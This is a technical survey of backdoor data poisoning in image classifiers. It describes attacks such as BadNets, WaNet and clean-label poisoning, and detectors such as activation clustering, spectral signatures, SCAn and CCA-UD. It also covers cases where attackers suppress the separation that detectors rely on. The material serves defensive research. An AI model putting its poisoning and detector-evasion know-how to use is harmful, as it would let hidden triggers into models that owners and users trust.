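# Detecting backdoored training data by analysing each class's internal representations

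## How a training set is backdoored and what a defender can inspect

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of pictures, each with a class name, or label. Companies and researchers often take these collections from the open web, crowdsourcing workers or data vendors without checking them closely. An attacker who slips altered pictures into the collection can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the trained model give the attacker's chosen output when a certain pattern or transformation, the trigger, is present. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects.

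One way to detect a backdoor is to look for the traces it leaves inside the model. The defender sorts the training data by label, passes each class through the trained network and compares the network's internal activity across classes. *Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this by scrambling part of the network and measuring how the activity for each class changes.

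### One image in a BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced BadNets, the earliest backdoor attack of this kind, and demonstrated it on handwritten digits and traffic signs. Later researchers often run it on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. The example here is the version of the attack that Cai and colleagues use.

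An attacker stamps a 5×5-pixel grey-scale patch in the lower right corner of a frog photograph and changes its label from "frog" to "airplane". The attacker alters 5,000 pictures this way, or 10% of the training set, a share called the poisoning rate. Airplane is the target class, the label the attacker wants stamped pictures to receive. The victim then trains a network in the ordinary way, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. The frog's features don't help the network predict "airplane", but the patch does, because all 5,000 stamped pictures share the patch and the label. The network therefore learns to associate the patch with airplanes, as it does wings and sky. When the attacker later stamps the patch on a photograph of a truck, the network classifies it as an airplane.

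The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Cai and colleagues measured a rate of 100% on ResNet-20, a small standard network, while accuracy on clean images was 91.4%. Clean accuracy gives the owner little warning of a backdoor. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, a backdoor triggered by a single bright pixel raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

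The attacker can also use far fewer than 5,000 images. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough. Using fewer images makes the attack harder to detect by counting labels. If the attacker draws 5,000 images evenly from the ten classes and relabels them as airplanes, the airplane class grows to 9,500 images and every other class falls to 4,500, so anyone who knows that the benchmark is balanced can identify the target class. With 75 images, the class sizes barely change, so this check is of little use.

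The example is an all-to-one attack because every triggered picture is assigned to one class. In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own target, usually the next class in the list, so triggered frogs are labelled as horses and triggered horses as ships. In an untargeted attack, the poisoned images receive random wrong labels, and the attacker only wants the model to make mistakes. Per-class analysis can compare the one poisoned class in an all-to-one attack with nine clean ones, but the other two attacks poison every class and leave no clean ones for comparison.

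### Warped images and correct labels

A grey square on a picture of a frog is easy to spot. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) instead uses a slight, smooth distortion of the whole picture, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched a little, so the trigger adds no foreign object. Human inspectors misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.55% of the time, and the backdoored model classified 94.15% of clean images correctly.

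WaNet also has a "noise mode", in which some training images get a different warp and keep their correct labels. This teaches the network to react only to the attacker's particular warp. A defender who examines such a training set will therefore find altered images that do not teach the backdoor by themselves. In the original attack, Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model. Such an attacker has more control than someone who can only contribute data.

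WaNet, in its usual form, still relabels its pictures, and anyone who checks can see that a frog labelled "airplane" is wrong. A clean-label attack alters images but leaves their labels correct. Tsipras and colleagues showed that stamping the patch on real airplanes is not enough. Even with a quarter of a class stamped, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten possible targets. The network can recognise an airplane by its wings, so it relies little on the patch. Effective clean-label attacks also change the pictures subtly to make their ordinary content harder to learn, so that the trigger becomes the easier cue. When Tsipras and colleagues added such changes, the attack passed 50% success on half the classes with only 75 images. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that needs only 0.05% of the training set.

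The images a defender finds in the target class depend on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. If the target class is airplane, BadNets adds stamped frogs, trucks and cats to it, while a clean-label attack leaves only airplanes, some of them doctored, and the poisoned and clean images may differ much less.

### Layers, channels and representations

The usual image classifier in this literature is a convolutional network, which processes a picture in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. A convolutional layer does this with filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the image and each respond to a local pattern. One filter's responses at all positions form a map called a channel. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour,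 and later layers to more complex shapes.

The first layer of Gu and colleagues' digit classifier has 16 filters and turns a 28×28 image into 16 channels of 24×24 numbers. The next step halves each channel's height and width. The second layer then applies 32 filters, each of which reads all 16 channels through a 5×5 window, so its weights form a 32×16×5×5 block (output channels, input channels, height and width). The order of the 16 input channels is fixed. For example, the seventh slice of every filter fits the seventh input channel. Channel shuffling works by breaking this match.

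The second layer's 32 channels, reduced to 4×4 each, make a list of 512 numbers. The vector of activations that a layer produces for an input is the input's representation at that layer. The network's final part, the head, converts the representation into one score per class. Since each representation is a point in a space of many dimensions, a defender can measure distances between pictures' representations, look for groups among them, or record how far disturbing the network moves them. Methods use different layers. Cai and colleagues use the output of the last convolutional layer, while Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the last hidden layer before the class scores.

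### Which samples, which class, and whether at all

"Backdoor detection" can mean three different tasks, and papers often switch between them. A defender may want to find and delete the samples the attacker altered, identify the target class, or determine whether the dataset or the model contains a backdoor at all.

Chen and colleagues set out to decide whether the data contains poison and, if so, which points are poisoned. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, aim to determine whether the model is backdoored and then which class is poisoned, but they do not try to find poisoned samples. Some methods combine these tasks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, first screen for suspicious classes and then look for poisoned samples only inside those. Their sample-level test was usable only after the screening had picked out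 the right class. When they removed the screening, their method still caught practically all the poison, but the share of clean images that it wrongly flagged rose from at most 1.96% to between 47% and 63%.

A detector that succeeds at one task can fail at another. It can correctly flag a model as backdoored but name the wrong target class, and a count of correctly classified models would not include that error. Even when it names the right class, the defender still has thousands of images to sort. In an all-to-all attack, there is no single target class to name.

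Whether the training data is poisoned is also a separate question from whether the model has a backdoor. Tsipras and colleagues found that random flips and crops, a routine part of training, made a clean-label attack with a patch in one corner essentially useless, so the model had almost no working backdoor despite the poison in its training set. A model can also be backdoored without poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that tamper with a model's weights directly, which may leave nothing in the training data to find.

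### Before the final model and after it

A defender can screen the training data to clean it before training the model that will be deployed, or inspect a finished model to decide whether to trust it. Even for screening, the per-class methods all need a network that has been trained on the suspect data.

Chen and colleagues explain that the poisoned network gives a stamped frog and a real airplane the same label for different reasons. The airplane's label comes from its own features, while the frog's comes from frog features together with the trigger. That difference shows in the activations. A network trained without the poisoned data would not have learned to associate the trigger with the airplane label, so it would classify the stamped frog as a frog.

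A clean network can still help by exposing wrong labels. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. Among the 300 images whose labels fitted its predictions worst, about 20 were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. But this check requires trusted data and depends on the poisoned images having wrong labels, which clean-label attacks avoid.

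Data screening therefore usually involves training twice. The defender trains a first network on all the data, uses it to find the poisoned examples, and trains the final model on what remains. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) work in this setting in *FLARE*, as do Yang and colleagues. Cai and colleagues instead start with an already trained model and its training data, and cite avoiding retraining as an advantage. This saves training when the model already exists, but a defender who has only the data must still train a network first.

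The methods also differ in whether they need clean data. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes in every threat model that the defender has a set of trusted samples. Cai and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because a user who cannot vouch for the training set often has no clean samples from the same source, and public images may differ too much to replace them. The number of trusted samples needed can also grow with the number of classes. Yang and colleagues use 30 trusted images per class, which comes to 300 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

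Some auditors do not have the training data. Yu and colleagues feed random vectors into the head of the model and need no images. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use a small clean set to fit small add-on weights to the suspect model for each class in turn. They report results at a poisoning rate of 20%. If the poisoned images were drawn equally from all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the target class would then hold 14,000 images and each other class 4,000. A defender with the data could find this imbalance by counting the images in each class, but their auditor cannot.

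| Work | Suspect training data | Network | Trusted clean data | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | yes | defender trains it | none | poisoned samples |
| Hou and colleagues | yes | defender trains it | none | poisoned samples |
| Yang and colleagues | yes | defender trains it | 30 images per class | suspicious classes, then samples |
| Cai and colleagues | yes | already trained | none | target class and verdict |
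| Yu and colleagues | no | already trained | none | verdict and target class |
| Arazzi and Nocera | no | already trained | small set | target class |

### Measuring attacks and detectors

The poisoning rate, as defined above, is a share of the whole training set. Papers on clean-label attacks often give the share of the target class instead, which is ten times as large on CIFAR-10. *Narcissus* poisons 0.05% of the training set, or 0.5% of the target class. In Cai and colleagues' clean-label experiments, the attacker alters every image of the target class. This is 10% of the dataset, the same rate as in their BadNets experiments, but it leaves no clean images under that label.

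Definitions of the attack success rate also vary slightly. Tsipras and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class, while Abbasi and colleagues include them. With ten equally sized classes, a perfectly accurate model that ignored the trigger would have an attack success rate of 0% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned cases that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags by mistake. A "case" may be a sample, a class or a model, so the same percentage can mean different things. Against BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 98.20% and a false positive rate of 1.02%, counted over samples. The detector therefore flags 491 of the 500 poisoned images and about 505 of the 49,500 clean ones, so roughly half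 of the images the defender discards are clean. Yu and colleagues report a false positive rate of 2.11%, counted over models, which is about 15 false alarms in 700 clean models.

Both rates depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which is how *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines it. Ties count as half, as in the formula of *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

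Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models the scores 5.0, 3.1 and 1.2, and four clean models the scores 2.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model. A pair counts for 1 point if the backdoored model scores higher and half a point if the two tie. The backdoored models with 5.0 and 3.1 each score higher than all four clean ones, for 8 points. The one with 1.2 scores higher than two clean models and ties with another, for 2.5 points. The AUROC is 10.5 / 12 = 0.875.

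With an alarm threshold of 2, this detector would catch two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flag one of the four clean ones. With a threshold of 3, it would catch the same two and flag no clean models. The AUROC is 0.875 in both cases, so it doesn't help a defender with a single suspect model choose between the thresholds.

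## Whether poisoned samples form a separate group inside their class

After a BadNets attack, the images labelled "airplane" include frog images stamped with a trigger as well as real airplanes. If the two kinds lie far enough apart in representation space, a defender can find the poisoned images by looking for a split within the class, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) defines latent separability as the assumption that, in the representation space of a network trained on the poisoned data, the target class's poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters, while each other class forms a single cluster. A detector built on this assumption checks whether the samples with each label form more than one cluster and, if they do, removes the one suspected of being poisoned. It misses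 the attack if the target class doesn't split, and may raise a false alarm if a clean class does.

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for the separation, which can both be true. First, the trigger produces a dominant signal. For the network to classify a frog image stamped with the trigger patch as an airplane, its response to the patch must outweigh its response to the frog's own features. It therefore learns an excessively strong response to the patch, and only poisoned images produce that response. Second, the network learns a separate shortcut rule. Linking the patch to the airplane class has little to do with recognising wings, so the network in effect learns two unrelated tasks and need not represent their samples alike.

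In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how often the trigger alone is enough to get an image assigned to the target class. They added 200 images stamped with the trigger, all from one class, to a training set of traffic signs, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The resulting network assigned 54.6% of stamped images from across all classes to the target class, and 98.7% of stamped random images that belonged to no class. The trigger was almost always enough when the image contained no familiar sign, which fits both explanations.

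Chen and colleagues attribute the split more to the frog features that remain in a stamped image, since the network must distinguish frogs from airplanes to classify clean images correctly. In their plots, poisoned samples lie close to clean samples of their original class. This explanation does not apply to clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned image shows a real airplane.

### Splitting each class in two

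Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, takes the last hidden layer's activations for every training image and analyses each label separately. It first reduces each image's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions. It does this with independent component analysis, which looks for components that vary independently of one another. It then splits each label's images into two groups using k-means clustering with k = 2. This algorithm places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

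K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender still has to judge the split. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. Real airplanes should come out as airplanes and stamped frogs as frogs. The score is the number of images that receive their own label divided by the number that go to the most common other class, and a score below 1 indicates poison. Poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, but the method requires another training run.
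- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison splits 15/85. The rule is cheap but less reliable. One clean class split 30/70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71.
- **Silhouette score.** This compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group, so a high score means two well-separated groups. Clean classes scored up to 0.11 and poisoned ones from 0.09 to 0.33. The warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

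In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Splitting each class's activations into two groups separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%, so the high accuracy depended mostly on the learned representation. The attack was all-to-all, with poisoned images of each digit labelled as the next digit. Activation clustering can handle such an attack because it looks for a split inside each class and does not need clean classes for comparison.

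Later results on MNIST were much weaker when only a small share of the target class was poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) varied this share in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*. At 9.6%, activation clustering caught 39.5% of the poisoned images, and at 2.5% it caught none. K-means works poorly on groups of very unequal size. Guo and colleagues also took their poisoned images from all the other digits, whereas in the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, each class's poisoned images came from a single digit, which may have made them easier to separate.

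### Ranking images along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank the images in a class instead of dividing them. Suppose the class has n images with representations r₁ to rₙ. The defender computes their mean, m, and subtracts it from each representation. The next step is to find v, the direction of length 1 along which these centred representations vary most. In linear algebra, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred representations. Each image's outlier score is its squared projection onto v:

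τᵢ = ((rᵢ − m) · v)²

The defender must also supply ε, an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. The method removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the network on the rest.

Suppose a class has eight clean images and two poisoned ones, each represented by two numbers. The mean of the ten representations is (1, 0).

| Images | Representation | After subtracting the mean | Score |
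|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squares of the centred horizontal coordinates add up to 44, and those of the vertical coordinates to 4. The products of the two coordinates add up to 0, so v is the horizontal direction (1, 0), and each image's score is the square of its centred horizontal coordinate. The poisoned images have the highest scores. With ε = 2, the method removes three images, both poisoned ones and one clean one.

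The method works here because the poison creates the direction of greatest variation. If p is the poisoned share of the class and d is the distance between the clean and poisoned means, mixing the two groups adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along the line between the means. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, while variation among the clean images contributes only 0.4.

Tran and colleagues prove that the ranking separates the groups, apart from a small fraction of each, if d² is at least 6σ²/p. Here d is the gap between the group means, p is the fraction of the class that is poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee requires a gap of at least 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is, which shows why rare poison is harder to find. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not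 try to find the smallest constant.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 poisoned images, which made up 5% or 10% of the target class but about 0.5% or 1% of the training set. Adding poisoned airplanes to the bird class raised that class's largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised its largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884. With 500 poisoned images, one round of removal left at most seven in the training set. With 250, the worst result left 57, but after retraining the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Applying the same ranking to raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

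### What the ranking leaves out

Each score measures an image relative to its own class. Every class, poisoned or not, has a direction of greatest variation and some images that lie far along it. If the two images at (5, 0) in the example were real but unusual airplanes, such as seaplanes, their scores would still be 16. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether such harmless outliers would cause errors.

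The removal rule doesn't identify the target class either, because it removes the same number of images from every class. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total, of which at least 7,000 are clean. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93% after retraining, but losing so many clean images might reduce accuracy on a dataset with fewer images per class.

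A defender could instead compare the largest singular values of different classes. But these values differ even between clean classes (1,194 for birds and 1,017 for cats), so the defender would also need a rule for deciding when a class is an outlier.

*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods against 12 attacks at a poisoning rate of 5%, using three datasets and six network designs. The average AUROC on the training data was 0.826 for activation clustering and 0.638 for spectral signatures. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to not knowing which class is the target.

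Knowing the target class is not always enough to find the poisoned images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) gave the method the poisoned class, which contained 100 poisoned images among 800, and let it flag 135 images. The method found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of source and target classes, and almost half of them for one pair. The poisoned and clean images in this attack were not well separated.

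Researchers still use spectral signatures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the procedure label by label to models trained on program code. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) flags samples whose scores are well above the class mean instead of removing a fixed number. This can leave a class without outliers intact, but it would still flag the seaplanes.

### Correcting for the clean images' own spread

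Spectral signatures can also fail when the clean images vary widely in a direction unrelated to the trigger. Suppose the four clean images at (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the example move to (0, 10) and (0, −10). The vertical squares now add up to 400, compared with 44 for the horizontal ones, so v becomes vertical. Those clean images score 100 each and the poisoned images score 0.

SPECTRE (Hayase et al., 2021) addresses this by first whitening the space, which means rescaling it so that the clean images spread equally in all directions. In the modified example, the clean images have a variance of 0.5 horizontally and 50 vertically. Once each coordinate is divided by the square root of its clean variance, the class as a whole again varies most in the horizontal direction. The poisoned images then score 32, and no clean image scores more than 8.

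The defender does not know which images are clean, so SPECTRE needs a robust covariance estimate, one that a minority of outliers cannot distort much. Ordinary whitening would use all ten images, poison included, and make their total spread equal in every direction, so no direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a general case of this kind, in which filtering fails both without whitening and with whitening based on an ordinary covariance estimate.

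Some attacks go undetected even with a robust estimate. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that carried a backdoor. SPECTRE amplified the poisoned samples' signature in some cases, but it could not separate the poisoned samples from clean ones in a CIFAR-10 test.

### Testing for one group or two

SCAn, a method by Tang and colleagues, tests whether two groups describe a class better than one. It models each representation as r = μ + e, where μ is the identity that members of a class share and e is the variation between them, such as differences in lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class, so a defender can estimate its covariance matrix, S, from a small set of clean images and apply it to the suspect data.

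For each class, SCAn assigns the images to two groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, moves each image to the group that fits it better, and repeats until the groups settle. It then measures how much the second group improves the fit:

J = Σ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

Here μ is the identity of the whole class, and μⱼ is the identity of the group containing the image. Each term is the image's squared distance from μ minus its squared distance from μⱼ, with both distances measured relative to ordinary variation.

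In the original ten-image example, with plain averages as the identities, the squared distances to the class mean add up to 48, and the squared distances to the two group means add up to 8. The variance is 0.5 in each direction, so J = (48 − 8) / 0.5 = 80. For the eight clean images alone, the best split lowers the total only from 8 to 4, so J = (8 − 4) / 0.5 = 8.

A second group always improves the fit somewhat, so SCAn compares J across classes. It normalises the J values, converts each to an anomaly index and reports any class whose index is above e² (about 7.39). Unlike a ranking within each class, this comparison can identify the target class.

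Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on source-specific backdoors, whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. The network must therefore also use the rest of the image, and the trigger dominates its representation less. On traffic signs, with thresholds set to catch 95% of target classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes, while SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15%. Against ordinary backdoors, neither method wrongly flagged any clean classes. Qi and colleagues later found that the source-specific attack still leaves poisoned and clean samples notably separated when the network trains with standard random changes to its images, so the degree of separation also depends on the training procedure.

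SCAn needs only a small set of trusted images. In one experiment, clean data equal to 0.3% of the dataset was enough, and in another, SCAn still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. Its comparison across classes becomes less reliable when the attacker targets many of them. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss target classes once there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. SCAn also assumes that images vary to the same degree within every class, which is plausible for faces and traffic signs but less so for a dataset in which some classes are much more varied than others.

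### Allowing any number of groups

A class may contain several natural groups, and the poison may form more than one. *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) describes a method called cluster impurity, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to each class's representations. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a better fit but penalises extra clusters. The representations alone are not enough to identify a poisoned cluster, so the method then blurs the images in each cluster and counts how many predictions change. Blurring damages a small trigger more than a large object such as an airplane, so predictions should change often in a poisoned cluster.

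Xiang and colleagues tested cluster impurity on CIFAR-10 with a trigger that altered a single pixel. It caught at least 96.2% of the poisoned images and removed at most 0.4% of the clean ones. Activation clustering caught between 62.2% and 85.1%, even though Xiang and colleagues gave it the right class and cluster. Spectral signatures caught between 44.3% and 66.6% while discarding half of the clean images.

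*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well. But most of the poisoned clusters that Xiang and colleagues found contained only poisoned samples. They suggest that their method succeeded partly because it used all the layer's features instead of a compressed version. A clustering method's failure to separate poisoned from clean samples is therefore weak evidence that the two groups are not separate.

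The blurring test can miss smooth triggers, because they survive blurring, and clean-label attacks, because a poisoned image of an airplane still shows an airplane after blurring. In Guo and colleagues' MNIST tests, cluster impurity had an AUROC of 0.964 against a small patch, 0.178 against a smooth brightness ramp and 0.488 against a clean-label attack.

Guo and colleagues' method, CCA-UD, also infers the number of clusters from the data. It compresses the representations to two dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then groups points in dense regions with DBSCAN, which can handle clusters of very different sizes. With this compression, the method worked about equally well at every layer Guo and colleagues tried.

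CCA-UD tests a cluster in the airplane class by subtracting the average representation of trusted airplane images from the cluster's average. It adds this difference to the representations of trusted images from other classes and passes the results through the head. If the head classifies enough of them as airplanes, the cluster counts as poisoned. When the cluster consists of frog images stamped with the trigger, the difference contains the trigger's features. For a cluster of seaplanes, the difference should reflect only ordinary variation among airplanes, which would not normally make the head classify a truck as an airplane.

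Guo and colleagues compared four of the methods on MNIST with a 3×3-pixel trigger and wrong labels. Their AUROC values for finding poisoned images in the target class were:

| Poisoned share of the target class | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.876 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 18.6% | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
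| 35.9% | 0.998 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55.0% | 0.001 | 0.953 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

When 35.9% of the class was poisoned, activation clustering separated the groups almost perfectly. But it caught no poison with the threshold that Guo and colleagues had set on clean data, because the smaller group was too large to look suspicious. At 55%, an AUROC of 0.001 means that the ranking was almost exactly backwards. The groups were still separate, but activation clustering and SCAn both treat the smaller group as poisoned, and that group was now the clean one.

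Activation clustering was worse at finding clean-label poison. With 18.6% of the class poisoned by the same small patch, its AUROC was 0.746, compared with 0.997 when the labels were wrong. SCAn reached 0.985 and CCA-UD 0.991 on the same clean-label attack, so the poisoned samples were still separable, although k-means often failed to separate them. Unlike activation clustering, both of these methods used trusted images.

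### Classes with natural subgroups

Natural differences within a clean class could hide poisoned samples or be mistaken for them. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s. Two-way clustering separated clean from poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy, even though each group contained three digits. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and added poisoned cars. Spectral signatures removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

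Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the network must learn to distinguish 6s from the merged class, but doesn't have to distinguish 7s from 8s once they share a label. The poisoned images therefore differ from the clean ones more than the clean subgroups differ from one another.

These experiments show that natural subgroups need not hide the poison, but they provide less evidence about false alarms. The merged digit class split 30/70 when it was clean, so a rule based on group size could wrongly flag it as poisoned. How often clean classes split also depends on the data. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) reports that the mixture model found one cluster in a clean MNIST class and two in a poisoned one, as latent separability predicts. On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues found 18 clusters across ten classes, and only one of the clusters had high impurity. Several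 clean classes must therefore have split, which contradicts the assumption that each clean class forms a single cluster.

### A class in which every image is poisoned

When the attacker alters the whole target class, as in the clean-label experiments of Cai and colleagues, the class has no clean group to separate from the poisoned samples. In the variance formula, p = 1, so p(1 − p)d² is zero and the trigger adds nothing to the spread within the class. The whole class may have shifted in representation space, but subtracting the class mean removes that shift.

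K-means would still return two groups, most likely based on natural differences between airplanes. SCAn would find that a single group fits the data well, and spectral signatures would rank the most unusual airplanes first. CCA-UD could still detect the attack in principle, because it compares the class with trusted clean airplanes, but Guo and colleagues tested it only with poisoned shares up to 55%. A defender without trusted images has to compare the target class with other classes instead of looking for a split inside it.

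### Poisoned samples from an unknown class

The second group in a class need not carry a trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) studies training sets in which images of an undeclared class are labelled as a known one. For example, if there is no frog class and all the frog images are labelled "airplane", the network learns to treat frogs as a kind of airplane. This is poisoning but not a backdoor in the usual sense, since the network misclassifies ordinary frog images without a trigger.

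On CIFAR-10, the networks assigned 93.4% of new images from the hidden class to the target class. Their accuracy on the known classes was 93.0%, close to the 93.5% that clean networks achieved. On a ten-class subset of TinyImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time.

The experiments covered only detectors that inspect the finished model, so they do not show how well activation clustering or SCAn would do. Yang, Miller and Kesidis point out that clustering the training data might reveal the hidden class, but that a cluster would not prove that its images are mislabelled. Seaplanes and mislabelled frogs can both form a cluster within the airplane class, and telling them apart requires other evidence, such as looking at the images.

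The size of the group can also mislead. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, all 5,000 training images of the hidden class were added to the 5,000 of the target class. A perfect clustering would split the target class in half, and an even split indicates clean data under Chen and colleagues' relative-size rule. On a balanced dataset, counting the images under each label would work better.

Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, two established detectors that inspect only the model, had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.58 on CIFAR-10. Yang, Miller and Kesidis instead search for an input that the network classifies confidently even though its features match none of the known classes. Using 30 clean images per known class, their method had an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on the TinyImageNet subset. These figures come from 90 attacked models and only ten clean ones per dataset, so the false positive rate is uncertain.

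### When the groups do not separate

Poisoned samples often form a separate group, but a backdoor can succeed without this separation. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned networks. Silhouette scores for sets of clean images overlapped with those for sets that also contained triggered images, and many of the clean sets scored higher. These networks had no poisoned training examples from which to learn a separate rule for the trigger.

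Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only part of the training data can suppress the separation between poisoned and clean samples and still plant a working backdoor. A class that forms a single group may therefore still be poisoned.

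## Whether a trigger is carried by only a few channels

Clustering and ranking methods look for a split between the poisoned and clean samples of a class. Channel shuffling relies instead on Cai and colleagues' hypothesis that trigger features occupy only a few channels, while ordinary image features spread over many. If so, reordering the channels should affect a frog image stamped with the trigger differently from a real airplane image.

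The hypothesis draws on earlier observations that a trigger is a simple shortcut and that a few channels activate only on triggered images. By contrast, a network has to combine many features to tell an airplane from a bird or a ship.

### How active each channel is

Cai and colleagues define a channel's activation level as the average magnitude of the numbers in its map. A channel counts as activated if its level is above 20% of the highest level in the same layer. In the second-last layer of a network backdoored with BadNets, a triggered input produced an exceptionally high level in one channel, and no other channel was activated. A clean input produced more even levels. Clean-label and WaNet backdoors showed the same tendency, and the contrast was clearer in later layers.

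Because the cut-off is relative, one very active channel can make all the others count as inactive. Suppose a layer has four channels and a frog photograph gives them the levels 1, 3, 1 and 3. The cut-off is 0.6, so all four are activated. If the trigger raises the first channel to 20, the cut-off becomes 4 and only that channel counts as activated, although the other three respond as before. A low count therefore shows that one channel dominates, but the frog's features may still be present.

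The dominant response seems to come from training on poisoned data, not from the patch alone. *UNIT* (2024) compares the activations of selected neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. The poisoned images produced much higher activations in backdoored networks, but adding the BadNets patch made no visible difference in a clean network.

### What happens when the channels are removed

High activity in a channel does not prove that the backdoor depends on it. Removing the channel is a better test, which Zheng, Tang and colleagues use in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They first measured how much each channel's map changed when they added the trigger to an image. In a network backdoored with BadNets, a few channels in some layers changed by an extremely large amount. Most of these channels also had weights that made them unusually sensitive to changes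 in the input, so a defender can look for them in the weights without knowing the trigger.

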